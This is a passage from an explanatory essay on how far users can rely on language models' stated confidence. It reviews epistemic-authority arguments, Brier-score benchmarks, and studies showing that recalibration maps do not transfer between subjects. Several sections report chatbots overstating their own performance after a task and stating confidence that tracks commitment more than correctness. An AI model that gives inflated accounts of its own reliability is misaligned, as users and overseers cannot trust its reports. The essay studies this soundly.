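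If the question is yes or no and the errors are independent, the doctor and the system disagree on 34 scans in 100. The system is right on 27 of those and the doctor on 7. A doctor who always sides with the system is right 90% of the time, while one who sides with it in only half the disagreements is right 80% of the time. Siding with the system only some of the time lowers accuracy unless the doctor can tell in which disagreements the system is wrong.

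Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities in this sense, since what matters is reliability and not whether a system has beliefs. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, likewise hold that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. But Lange thinks three standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for people:

- An authority may not know something that the user knows. Users who are impressed by an AI's general success may wrongly assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
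- People can get stuck with a bad authority. A human one may give itself away by hesitating or contradicting itself, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such warning signs.
- Users who drop their own reasons may get none in return, because many systems deliver only a verdict.

The last two objections fit image classifiers better than chatbots, because a chatbot can give reasons and sometimes states doubts, though neither reliably shows how it reached its answer. The first objection applies to both. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann reply in defense of preemption that an authority's belief usually reflects a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence, so the layperson should stop relying on that evidence directly. That is plausible for a doctor who has examined the patient, but it fails for a chatbot if the patient forgot to type in the main symptom.

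Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's output is a weighty reason to be combined with the user's own. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
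4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

When none of these conditions holds, the rule has the same result as preemption. The first two conditions also require a track record broken down by subject, since nobody can recognise a validated field or a recurring error without scored answers. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify for deference, and that narrow medical imaging tools come closest.

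Lange also cites Bokros's *A deference model of epistemic authority* (2021), which judges the dispute by accuracy alone, measured by the Brier score. Bokros treats preemption as adopting the authority's probability outright, and defends it against critics who think laypeople can do better by occasionally overruling experts. Laypeople would gain accuracy this way only if they could reliably spot the expert's mistakes, and anyone who could do that would know more than the expert about those questions. If a trusted doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can refuse without rejecting deference in general, because the patient is more likely to have misjudged the doctor than to have received correct advice.

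Certainty about who is the authority is rare, however, so Bokros ends up with a weighted average:

new probability = *s* × authority's probability + (1 − *s*) × own probability

Here *s* is the user's probability that the authority is better placed to judge. If the authority says 95%, the user would otherwise say 50%, and *s* is 0.9, the result is 90.5%. The user's own opinion now affects the result, and Bokros takes this to vindicate the total evidence view in most cases. When *s* is close to 1, the two views hardly differ.

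### Accepting an answer without its confidence

The track-record argument is about which answer to accept, and a user can accept a model's answer without adopting its stated confidence. In the scan example, the doctor should always go with the system's verdict. But that verdict is right 95% of the time when the doctor's own reading agrees with it and only 79% of the time when it doesn't. The doctor's reading should therefore affect how sure the doctor is, even though it never changes the answer. The reading adds information because the doctor's errors are independent of the system's.

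The tests in this example showed that the system's answers are right 90% of the time. If the system stated 99% confidence on every scan, the tests would give the doctor no reason to believe the 99%. Deferring within a tested field is therefore a version of ignoring confidence, in which the user's credence in an answer is the system's accuracy in that field. To adopt the stated numbers as well, the user would need evidence that those numbers meet a standard such as total trust.

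Bokros's defence doesn't close this gap. Even if a model's stated confidence is more accurate than the user's own estimate, the user may be able to improve on it with the model's track record, for instance by reading "95%" as 85%. The user can do this without knowing the subject or being able to spot individual mistakes. Bokros would presumably reply that the model is then not an authority on how probable its answers are. That seems right, but the model could still be an authority on the answers themselves.

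Evidence from language models supports separating a model's commitment to an answer from the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence, then were shown their answers and could either commit to them or say "I don't know". In both the reasoning and non-reasoning models tested, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For the four non-reasoning models, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether a model would commit, but was little better than chance at predicting correctness.

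An answer can be worth using even if it is probably wrong. If the questions in the 100-answer record had four options each, an answer given at "60%" confidence would be right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess. A user with no better source and no time to check could reasonably choose that answer.

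## Does stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Even when users know a model's track record, its stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers have tested this on small open models and some of the strongest commercial ones, and found everything from very good separation to almost none.

### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

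The questions about √867 and the kiosk in Madrid come from ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are private so that developers can't train on them. Fifty test spatial reasoning, for example by asking where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Fifty need exact arithmetic, fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and fifty ask about things that only someone who was there could know. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 each time.

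Five of the fifteen models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 of blind guessing. Against the fairer benchmark of *a*(1 − *a*), taking stated confidence at face value was better than ignoring it for twelve models, including two of those five. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Ignoring confidence | Face value | With a record, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.098 |
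| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.179 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.174 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.239 | 0.227 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.244 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.247 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column is a rough estimate from the published ECE. The calibration error in the Brier formula is never smaller than the square of the ECE, so adjusting confidence by the model's track record would improve the face-value score on these same answers by at least about that much. Taking Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence at face value was no better than ignoring it, but a user who adjusted it by the model's track record would have scored about 0.04 better than one who ignored it.

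Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, by contrast, is worse than the score from ignoring its confidence, which is *a*(1 − *a*) for accuracy *a* and never more than 0.25. Nearly all its stated confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy was about the same in both ranges. A user would mostly learn from its track record to ignore its stated confidence.

In the Claude family, stated confidence became more useful with each release, even after allowing for the newer models' accuracy. Taking Opus's confidence at face value beat ignoring it by 0.029 in version 4.1, 0.041 in 4.5 and 0.079 in 4.6. For Sonnet, taking it at face value was worse by 0.007 in version 4, but better by 0.024 in 4.5 and 0.069 in 4.6. Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, shows that users can't assume a newer model's confidence will be more useful. Neither ConfidenceBench nor the later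 test by Meyer and colleagues covers models released since September 2026.

Part of the gain may be less useful than it looks. The four kinds of question differ greatly in difficulty, and a user can see without any help that a model is guessing about the colour of a kiosk. The researchers also gave the test to one human volunteer, who got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the arithmetic, 56% of the word look-ups and 28% of the unknowable questions. Someone who knew only those four percentages, and used them as the probabilities, would score 0.157. The volunteer scored 0.105, and ignoring confidence would have scored 0.208, so telling the question types apart accounts for about half of the improvement. (The comparison is rough, since the four figures average 66% and the paper gives the volunteer's overall accuracy as 70.5%.)

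Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage of 0.040 could disappear in this way if, for example, the model got 99% of the arithmetic and spatial questions right, 85% of the word look-ups and 48% of the unknowable ones.

The volunteer's score of 0.105 is almost level with the two best models, but it is weak evidence about people in general because it comes from one person in one session, with internet access and a minute per question. Missing answers also affect some of the models' figures. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, mostly on the word look-ups, where models often refused on copyright grounds. The researchers scored each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. That stops a model from gaining by refusing, but it means the researchers, not the model, supplied nearly a fifth of Nano's confidence figures.

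### Trivia, with large models and small ones

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, in which DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 stated their confidence in the same reply as the answer. AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Taking the stated confidence at face value gave a Brier score of 0.042 for DeepSeek and 0.049 for Sonnet, compared with 0.083 and 0.074 for ignoring it. Because the questions were all of one kind, a user would have found it harder than on ConfidenceBench to tell right answers from wrong ones without the stated confidence.

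These figures rest on very few mistakes, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. Each of DeepSeek's nine counts for a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower it by 0.11. One more mistake at 100% confidence would add about 0.01 to its Brier score, a quarter of DeepSeek's advantage over ignoring confidence.

The researchers also checked every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. The researchers dropped another question, about the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed. These corrections reduced DeepSeek's apparent mistakes from fourteen to nine.

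When the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and right looks overconfident. If it states 99% on a right answer, the penalty is 0.98 when it should be 0.0001. Four such cases among 99 questions would add 0.04 to DeepSeek's score, enough to double it and erase its advantage. Users who keep their own records risk the same error when they mark an answer wrong too quickly. Nobody rechecked the answers that matched the key in the audit, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong key would still count as right.

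How the researchers asked for confidence made a large difference. In a second request, they showed DeepSeek its own answer and asked for the probability that it was true. The average stated probability fell to 77.6%, although 90.9% of the answers were right. AUROC was still 0.920, but the Brier score rose to 0.132, which is worse than ignoring the stated probabilities. A user who took DeepSeek's confidence at face value would therefore have done well with the first request and badly with the second, even though the answers were the same. A user with a track record for the second request could have corrected much of the error, because right answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

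Smaller wording changes mattered less. The researchers asked again for confidence in the same answers, first in different words and then as the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold, enough to change which answers a user checks. Rephrasing raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927.

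Agreement between repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Some of the mistakes shared by all the repeats, such as naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance, were things the model had learned wrongly.

Longer answers are harder to judge. DeepSeek wrote five factual claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Of the 88 claims that the researchers could settle from Wikipedia, 83 were right and five were wrong. Average confidence was 92% on the right claims and 83% on the wrong ones. Confidence usually ranked right claims above wrong ones (AUROC 0.884), but a reader would be unlikely to take "83%" beside a claim as a warning.

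On the same kind of question, the stated confidence of much smaller models barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, published in April 2026, also used trivia questions from TriviaQA. The seven models it tested gave a confidence of 95% or more in 91.7% of their replies on average, but were right only 59% to 76% of the time. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

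By the formula given earlier, a record would be worth only 0.019 even with a 50-percentage-point difference in accuracy between answers at the top confidence level and the rest, because 91.7% of answers were at that level. The models' average confidence did follow question difficulty (a correlation of 0.50), which suggests they could partly distinguish hard questions from easy ones, but the confidence stated in any single reply reflected very little of this.

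The test also relied on one short prompt, and a better one might get more out of the models. Replacing the percentage with ten verbal categories made things worse, because most of the models stopped answering the question properly and their accuracy fell below 5%. Anyone who runs a small model on their own computer and simply asks for a percentage will probably learn little from that percentage.

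### When the questions get harder

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on school science and reading comprehension questions, which were easy for them.

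Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. When questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does, so overconfidence grows. Confidence also rises less than accuracy when questions get easier.

To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Based on official life tables, the chance of being within one year averaged 9.6%, but the models' stated chance averaged 34.2%. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed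 with difficulty.

The life-table test measures how well a model estimates a frequency, which isn't quite the same skill as noticing that its own answer is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the eleven models on the life tables, 0.025, but its ECE on ConfidenceBench was 0.198.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the same dependence on difficulty for twelve models. On standard tasks, average stated confidence minus accuracy ranged from −3 percentage points for the Claude model to +41 for a small Qwen model. On hard tasks, the difference ranged from +20 to +63 for the same two models.

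The worst figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. Scale AI's staff asked each model for an answer and a confidence, then computed a calibration error from the gaps between confidence and accuracy (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). This error is the square root of the average squared gap, so its square is the calibration error in the Brier formula. When the exam first came out, every model tested was right less than 10% of the time and had an error above 80%.

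By February 2026 the best models were more accurate but still badly calibrated. Scale AI figures in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* show GPT-5 Pro with 31.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 49%. The square of that error is 0.240. Resolution, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, can't exceed *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy. For GPT-5 Pro that limit is 0.216, so taking its confidence at face value must be worse than ignoring it, however well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro (45.9% accuracy, 50% error) and Claude Opus 4.6 (34.4%, 46%) could avoid the same result only if their confidence separated the two almost perfectly. These two models had the best Brier scores on ConfidenceBench.

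The exam exaggerates the problem because its makers included a question only if several leading models failed it. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, but if the examiners keep only the questions it gets wrong, it will appear 90% sure and never right. Not all the models in the February figures were used to select the questions, but models tend to share mistakes, so some of the effect probably remains. The answer key also has faults. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly confirmed this.

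Ordinary users don't pick questions because AI models get them wrong, so they should expect smaller errors than these. But users who turn to a chatbot only for what they couldn't find anywhere else may see similarly large errors.

Calibration error doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Kumaran tested this in eight models on four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, far below the trivia results for DeepSeek and Sonnet. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In the four models that didn't reason at length, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. In the reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

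The multiple-choice format explains part of this. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and is always sure when it knows and unsure when it guesses. It will be right 55% of the time, about the accuracy of some of Kumaran's models. Its confidence correctly shows when it is guessing, but its lucky guesses get the same low confidence as its unlucky ones, so its AUROC is only 0.86. The figures below 0.77 must have another cause as well, probably harder questions, where a model more often has a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

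### After the answer

People often ask a chatbot how well it did or whether it is sure. In a 2025 study led by Trent Cash at Carnegie Mellon University, people and four chatbots predicted their scores on trivia, American football results, the Oscars and a drawing game, then estimated afterwards how they had done. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. People then corrected their estimates, while the chatbots tended to become more confident. A person who had expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16. Gemini, which had recognised fewer than one drawing in 20, estimated that it had recognised 14.4 of 20.

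The researchers collected the data over two years, during which the companies updated their models, and overconfidence persisted throughout. But estimating a total score differs from stating confidence in a single answer. A model that greatly overestimates its total may still be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and a user who knows the model's actual accuracy doesn't need its estimate. The study is good evidence against asking a chatbot how reliable it is in general, but much weaker evidence about whether answers given with 95% confidence are right more often than those given with 60%.

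Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how models reconsider their answers. They mostly used Gemma 3 12B and measured its confidence from token probabilities, not from a stated number. Gemma first chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave it made-up advice, attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, and let it change its answer. The second prompt sometimes showed Gemma's first answer and sometimes hid it.

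Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it. Gemma wasn't simply copying the displayed answer, because in an easier task, picking the even number from a pair, it changed a wrong answer presented as its own 74.5% of the time.

When the adviser disagreed and Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes's rule, while agreement changed it by about the right amount. Suppose a model is 80% sure and a source with 70% accuracy picks the other option. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large takes its confidence to 37%, so it switches. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement. According to Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva's entry on the research site Synapse, the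 paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026.

If stated confidence behaves the same way, the number a model gives after a user asks "are you sure?" isn't comparable to the one in its first reply, and the number it gives after a user argues isn't comparable to either. A track record based on first replies wouldn't apply to the later numbers. The safest habit is to ask for the number the same way every time, in the original question, before expressing any opinion.

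### How training distorts confidence, and how it can help

An exam rewards guessing if it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that most AI benchmarks are scored this way, and uses two of the company's models to show that guessing can raise measured accuracy while also producing more errors. OpenAI proposed penalising confident errors more than abstentions.

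Training that rewards only right answers has the same flaw, and a further one. It teaches the model to answer when it doesn't know, and it pays nothing for an honest number, so a model that says 99% every time earns as much as one that reports its doubts. Adding the Brier score changes this. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, one such reward is

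reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

If a model states confidence *c* in an answer with a chance *q* of being right, its expected reward is *q*² − (*c* − *q*)². The model maximizes this by picking the answer most likely to be right, which makes *q*² as large as possible, and stating *q* as its confidence, which makes the penalty zero. It therefore has no reason to choose a less accurate answer because its confidence is easier to calibrate. At *q* = 0.7, the model earns an average of 0.49 by stating 0.7 and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

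Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the model on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight others, mostly of general knowledge.

| Further training | Accuracy, maths | Brier, maths | Accuracy, other | Brier, other |
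|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.332 | 45.4% | 0.452 |
| Reward for right answers | 64.2% | 0.311 | 43.9% | 0.503 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 65.3% | 0.144 | 44.0% | 0.311 |
| The same, after balanced examples | 67.2% | 0.128 | 45.7% | 0.232 |

Rewarding only right answers made the model better at mathematics but barely improved its stated confidence there, and it made the confidence worse on other subjects. The Brier reward cut the model's Brier score (lower is better) by more than half in mathematics. It also lowered the score on other subjects, but only to 0.311. Ignoring the stated confidence and giving every answer a probability equal to the model's accuracy on those subjects would score 0.25 or lower, whatever that accuracy was.

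The Brier reward is limited because a model learns only from the confidence levels it states during training. Before this training, Qwen and two other open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one in twenty replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. If a model almost never states 30%, training can rarely reinforce stating 30%, even when it would earn a higher reward. After training, Qwen's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easy one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

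Wang and colleagues dealt with this by first showing the model examples spread evenly over the whole scale. They drew 50 answers to each question and set the target for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. On a question that the model gets right 80% of the time, a right answer has a target of 90% and a wrong one 40%, so the average target across all the answers is still 80%. On the other subjects, taking stated confidence at face value was now roughly as good as ignoring it (last row of the table).

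Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had the same problem with Gemma 3 4B. The preregistered plan was to train the model to state how often it would get a question right in ten attempts, using only questions on which its most common answer was right. This left hardly any examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli added the questions that the model usually got wrong, AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. As a check, Cacioli also randomly shuffled the confidence targets, and AUROC stayed near 0.5.

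The retrained Gemma stated only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time at 95% and 22.3% of the time at 5%. Ignoring these figures gives a Brier score of 0.250, taking them at face value gives 0.206, and using the track record gives 0.175 (lower is better). This second experiment wasn't part of the registered plan, so it needs repeating. Retraining also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.7%, so someone who planned to act on every answer regardless of confidence would have been better off with the original model, even though its stated confidence was useless.

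## Does a record hold for new subjects, wordings and model versions?

A track record helps with a new answer only if that answer resembles the old ones. Users often switch subjects and developers keep changing the models, so even a user who has a good record of a model's past answers has to judge how far it applies.

### One easy subject and two hard ones

Suppose all the questions in the 100-answer record were about geography. The model got 76% of them right, and based on this record the user reads "95%" as 85% and "60%" as 40%. A table or curve that makes this correction is called a recalibration map. The user now asks the model 100 questions about local tax rules, and it gets only 38 right. It states 95% on 65 answers and gets 34 of them right, and it states 60% on the other 35 and gets 4 right.

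On tax questions, the model is therefore right 52% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and 11% of the time when it states 60%. A user who still reads those statements as 85% and 40% gets a Brier score of 0.296. A user who ignores confidence scores 0.236 if they know the model is right 38% of the time, but 0.380, the worst of the three, if they still believe the old accuracy of 76%. Ignoring confidence doesn't protect users from a change of subject, because their estimate of the model's accuracy also comes from a record.

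The user can correct the map by finding out the model's accuracy in the new subject, here 38%. In both subjects the model stated 95% on 89% of the answers it got right and on 50% of those it got wrong, so the old likelihood ratios still apply. Multiplying the new odds of 38 to 62 by those ratios gives a 52% chance of being right for answers stated at 95% and 11% for the others, and the Brier score falls to 0.198.

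Suppose the user instead asks 100 questions about popular misconceptions. The model again gets 38 right and again states 95% confidence on 65 answers, but only 23 of those 65 are right (35%), compared with 15 of the 35 answers at 60% confidence (43%). That could happen if the model is most confident about the claims people repeat most often, including false ones. Adjusting for the new overall accuracy can't correct the map from stated confidence to accuracy here, because the more confident answers are now less likely to be right.

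| Brier score (lower is better) | Tax rules | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Geography map | 0.296 | 0.395 |
| Geography map, corrected for the new accuracy | 0.198 | 0.288 |
| Ignoring confidence, new accuracy known | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| New map fitted to these answers | 0.198 | 0.234 |

In both hard subjects, the model has the same accuracy and gives the same number of answers at 95% confidence. The user can tell the two cases apart only by checking some answers at each confidence level. If the user checks 20 at each level, about 10 should be right at 95% and about 2 at the other level on tax, compared with about 7 and 9 on misconceptions.

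### Moving a map to another subject

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well maps fitted in one subject work in another. Two small language models answered questions in eight subjects, including arithmetic, programming, summarising and general knowledge. Thirteen other models judged the answers. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the small model's answer, and rated how correct that answer was from 0 to 1. The researchers treated this rating as a probability. For each judge, they fitted maps to 24 answers in one subject and tested them on 24 answers in another. They made 1,176 such transfers.

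They used several kinds of map, including temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number. Dividing by 2 turns a stated 95% into 81% and leaves 50% unchanged. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which shifts every probability up or down. The table gives average results for the eight main judges on the first model's answers.

| Map | Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
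| None | 0.414 | |
| Platt, from one other subject | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature, from one other subject | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, from the seven other subjects | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature, from 16 answers in the new subject | 0.243 | 9% |

Applying a map fitted on one subject to another usually helped, but mainly by making extreme confidence figures more moderate. Only the map fitted to the new subject beat the score of 0.25 that someone would get by giving every answer 50%. Platt scaling probably transferred poorly because its constant reflects how accurate the answers were in the old subject.

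Using a Platt map from another subject did more damage when the judge's unadjusted confidence numbers were better. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these maps made the score worse in 55% of cases and raised the average from 0.299 to 0.317. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they raised it from 0.232 to 0.284. Platt maps fitted to just 16 answers in the new subject lowered the average to 0.181 for the four judges and 0.180 for Sonnet. The trend needs confirming because Sonnet was the only leading commercial model in the test, but it suggests that maps from other subjects do the most harm to users of good models.

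The judges graded other models' answers and could see the reference answer, which is easier than judging one's own answer without it. Chance also explains some of the harm, since each test had only 24 answers.

Afrin and Shihab found little evidence that a map can be moved safely between subjects in which the model is about equally accurate. The difference in accuracy was only weakly correlated with how much a Platt map helped or harmed (0.25, with a margin of error that included zero), and the correlation was close to zero on the second model's answers (0.09). They also prove that a map can fail even when accuracy is equal. For example, a model might state 75% confidence on half its answers and 25% on the rest. In one subject those figures are correct, and in another they are swapped. The model is right half the time in both, but a map from one subject is 50 percentage points out on every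 answer in the other.

Simulations in the same paper support the distinction between the tax questions and the misconceptions. When only the accuracy changed, correcting for the true new accuracy cut the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173. When only the meaning of the judges' numbers changed, reweighting the old answers to resemble the new ones left the score at about 0.31. On the real subjects, estimating the new accuracy from the judges' numbers without marking any answers made the score worse in 49% of cases, so a user who wants to update the base rate should mark some answers.

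*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports the calibration of stated confidence by subject. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers after giving them, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 on factual questions, 0.11 on mathematics and 0.27 on logic. GPT-5.4's was 0.19, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively. A correction fitted to Claude's factual answers would have changed its stated confidence very little, so most of its error on logic would have remained.

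These figures probably overstate how badly the models do in ordinary use. Kale chose the questions so that right answers made up no more than 65% of any set, which makes a model look overconfident wherever it normally scores higher. This changes the accuracy but shouldn't change AUROC, which ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 for the two models. In all three subjects, answers given with higher confidence were still more likely to be right, as they were on the tax questions.

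Kale also trained predictors to estimate, from a model's internal activity before it answers, whether it will be right. After 500 training examples, their ECE averaged 0.19 on questions from the same dataset, 0.27 on another dataset in the same field and 0.56 in a different field. An error of 0.56 is too large for any resolution to offset, so users would have done better to ignore the predictions in a new field. Training on more examples brought no steady improvement. These predictors use far more information than a single stated number, but they still didn't carry over from, say, factual recall to mathematics.

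Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B further on mathematics and used the same practice answers to train a small companion network, which estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. They then tested the companion on factual questions without retraining it. The model answered 31% of these correctly but stated an average confidence of 91%, for an ECE of 0.612. The companion's ECE was 0.104, almost the same as on mathematics.

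The companion uses the model's internal activity behind a finished answer, while Kale's predictors had only the question. The companion also learned from many more examples. Ni and colleagues credit the variety of its training, which included early mistakes that the model later stopped making. A similar network that learned only from the fully trained model had an ECE of 0.176 on the factual questions. The companion was still worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on facts than on mathematics, with one version's AUROC falling from 0.896 to 0.726. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could use it but a chatbot user couldn't, and it doesn't change the model's stated confidence.

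### Specialist models

A doctor can't count on avoiding the problem by using a medical model. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four small models 1,179 questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, built for biomedicine, had an average ECE of 44.3%, compared with 27.7% for the general model Molmo. But another medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest of the four, 25.6%, so medical training doesn't always make confidence worse. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56 for all four, so even if corrected with a map, their confidence could hardly have helped a doctor choose which answers to believe.

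These models differ in many ways besides medical training. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and UltraMedical, a version of it with extra training on medical text. UltraMedical was slightly worse at choosing the definition of a medical term (74.1% against 76.1%, within the margin of error) and clearly worse at deciding whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon (53.1% against 58.8%). On the second task, UltraMedical was wrong and Llama was right in 368 cases, and in 367 of those UltraMedical had labelled an ordinary term as jargon.

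UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks. Keng and Sun measured confidence from token probabilities, so UltraMedical's stated confidence might behave differently. But the comparison shows that a map fitted to a general model can overstate the accuracy of a specialist built from it, even in the specialist's own field. As with the synthetic experts, which were reliable except in economics, users need a record of the model's performance in the subject where they plan to use it, whatever its makers designed it for.

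### Rewording the request

Small models can be much more sensitive to wording than DeepSeek and Claude were in Meyer and colleagues' test. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same questions in five forms, for example with the instructions in a different order or with three worked examples. They used a follow-up request to ask the models how confident they were.

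A track record built on four easier tests would have given a user little warning of how overconfident the five main models were on MMLU-Pro. They were right only 16% to 29% of the time on that test, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't remove the overconfidence. On the easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse.

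With one paraphrase of the question, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five tests. With most other wordings, it gave one in at least 80%. A track record that leaves out unreadable replies covers only the questions with readable ones, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Larger models may seldom have this problem. In Afrin and Shihab's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a readable figure all 320 times.

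Rewording also changed how often the models were right. Mistral-7B's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive differed by 50 percentage points between its best and worst wordings, while the smaller Phi-4-mini's differed by 8. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six commercial chatbots on current news varied a lot by region and fell sharply when prompts were imperfect. A record built from carefully written test questions may therefore overstate a model's accuracy on questions people type in a hurry.

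Asking a model to state its confidence can affect its answers. In Ni and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B with extra training solved 63.8% of the mathematics problems when it only had to answer, and 60.2% when it also had to state its confidence. Accuracy estimated without asking for confidence may therefore not apply when users ask for it.

Software teams that mark answers automatically could also mistake a change in their own instructions for a collapse in the model's accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored one multiple-choice test by reading the first character of each reply. When they asked the models to reason before answering, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%, because replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered almost all the lost accuracy.

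### Asking the same question again

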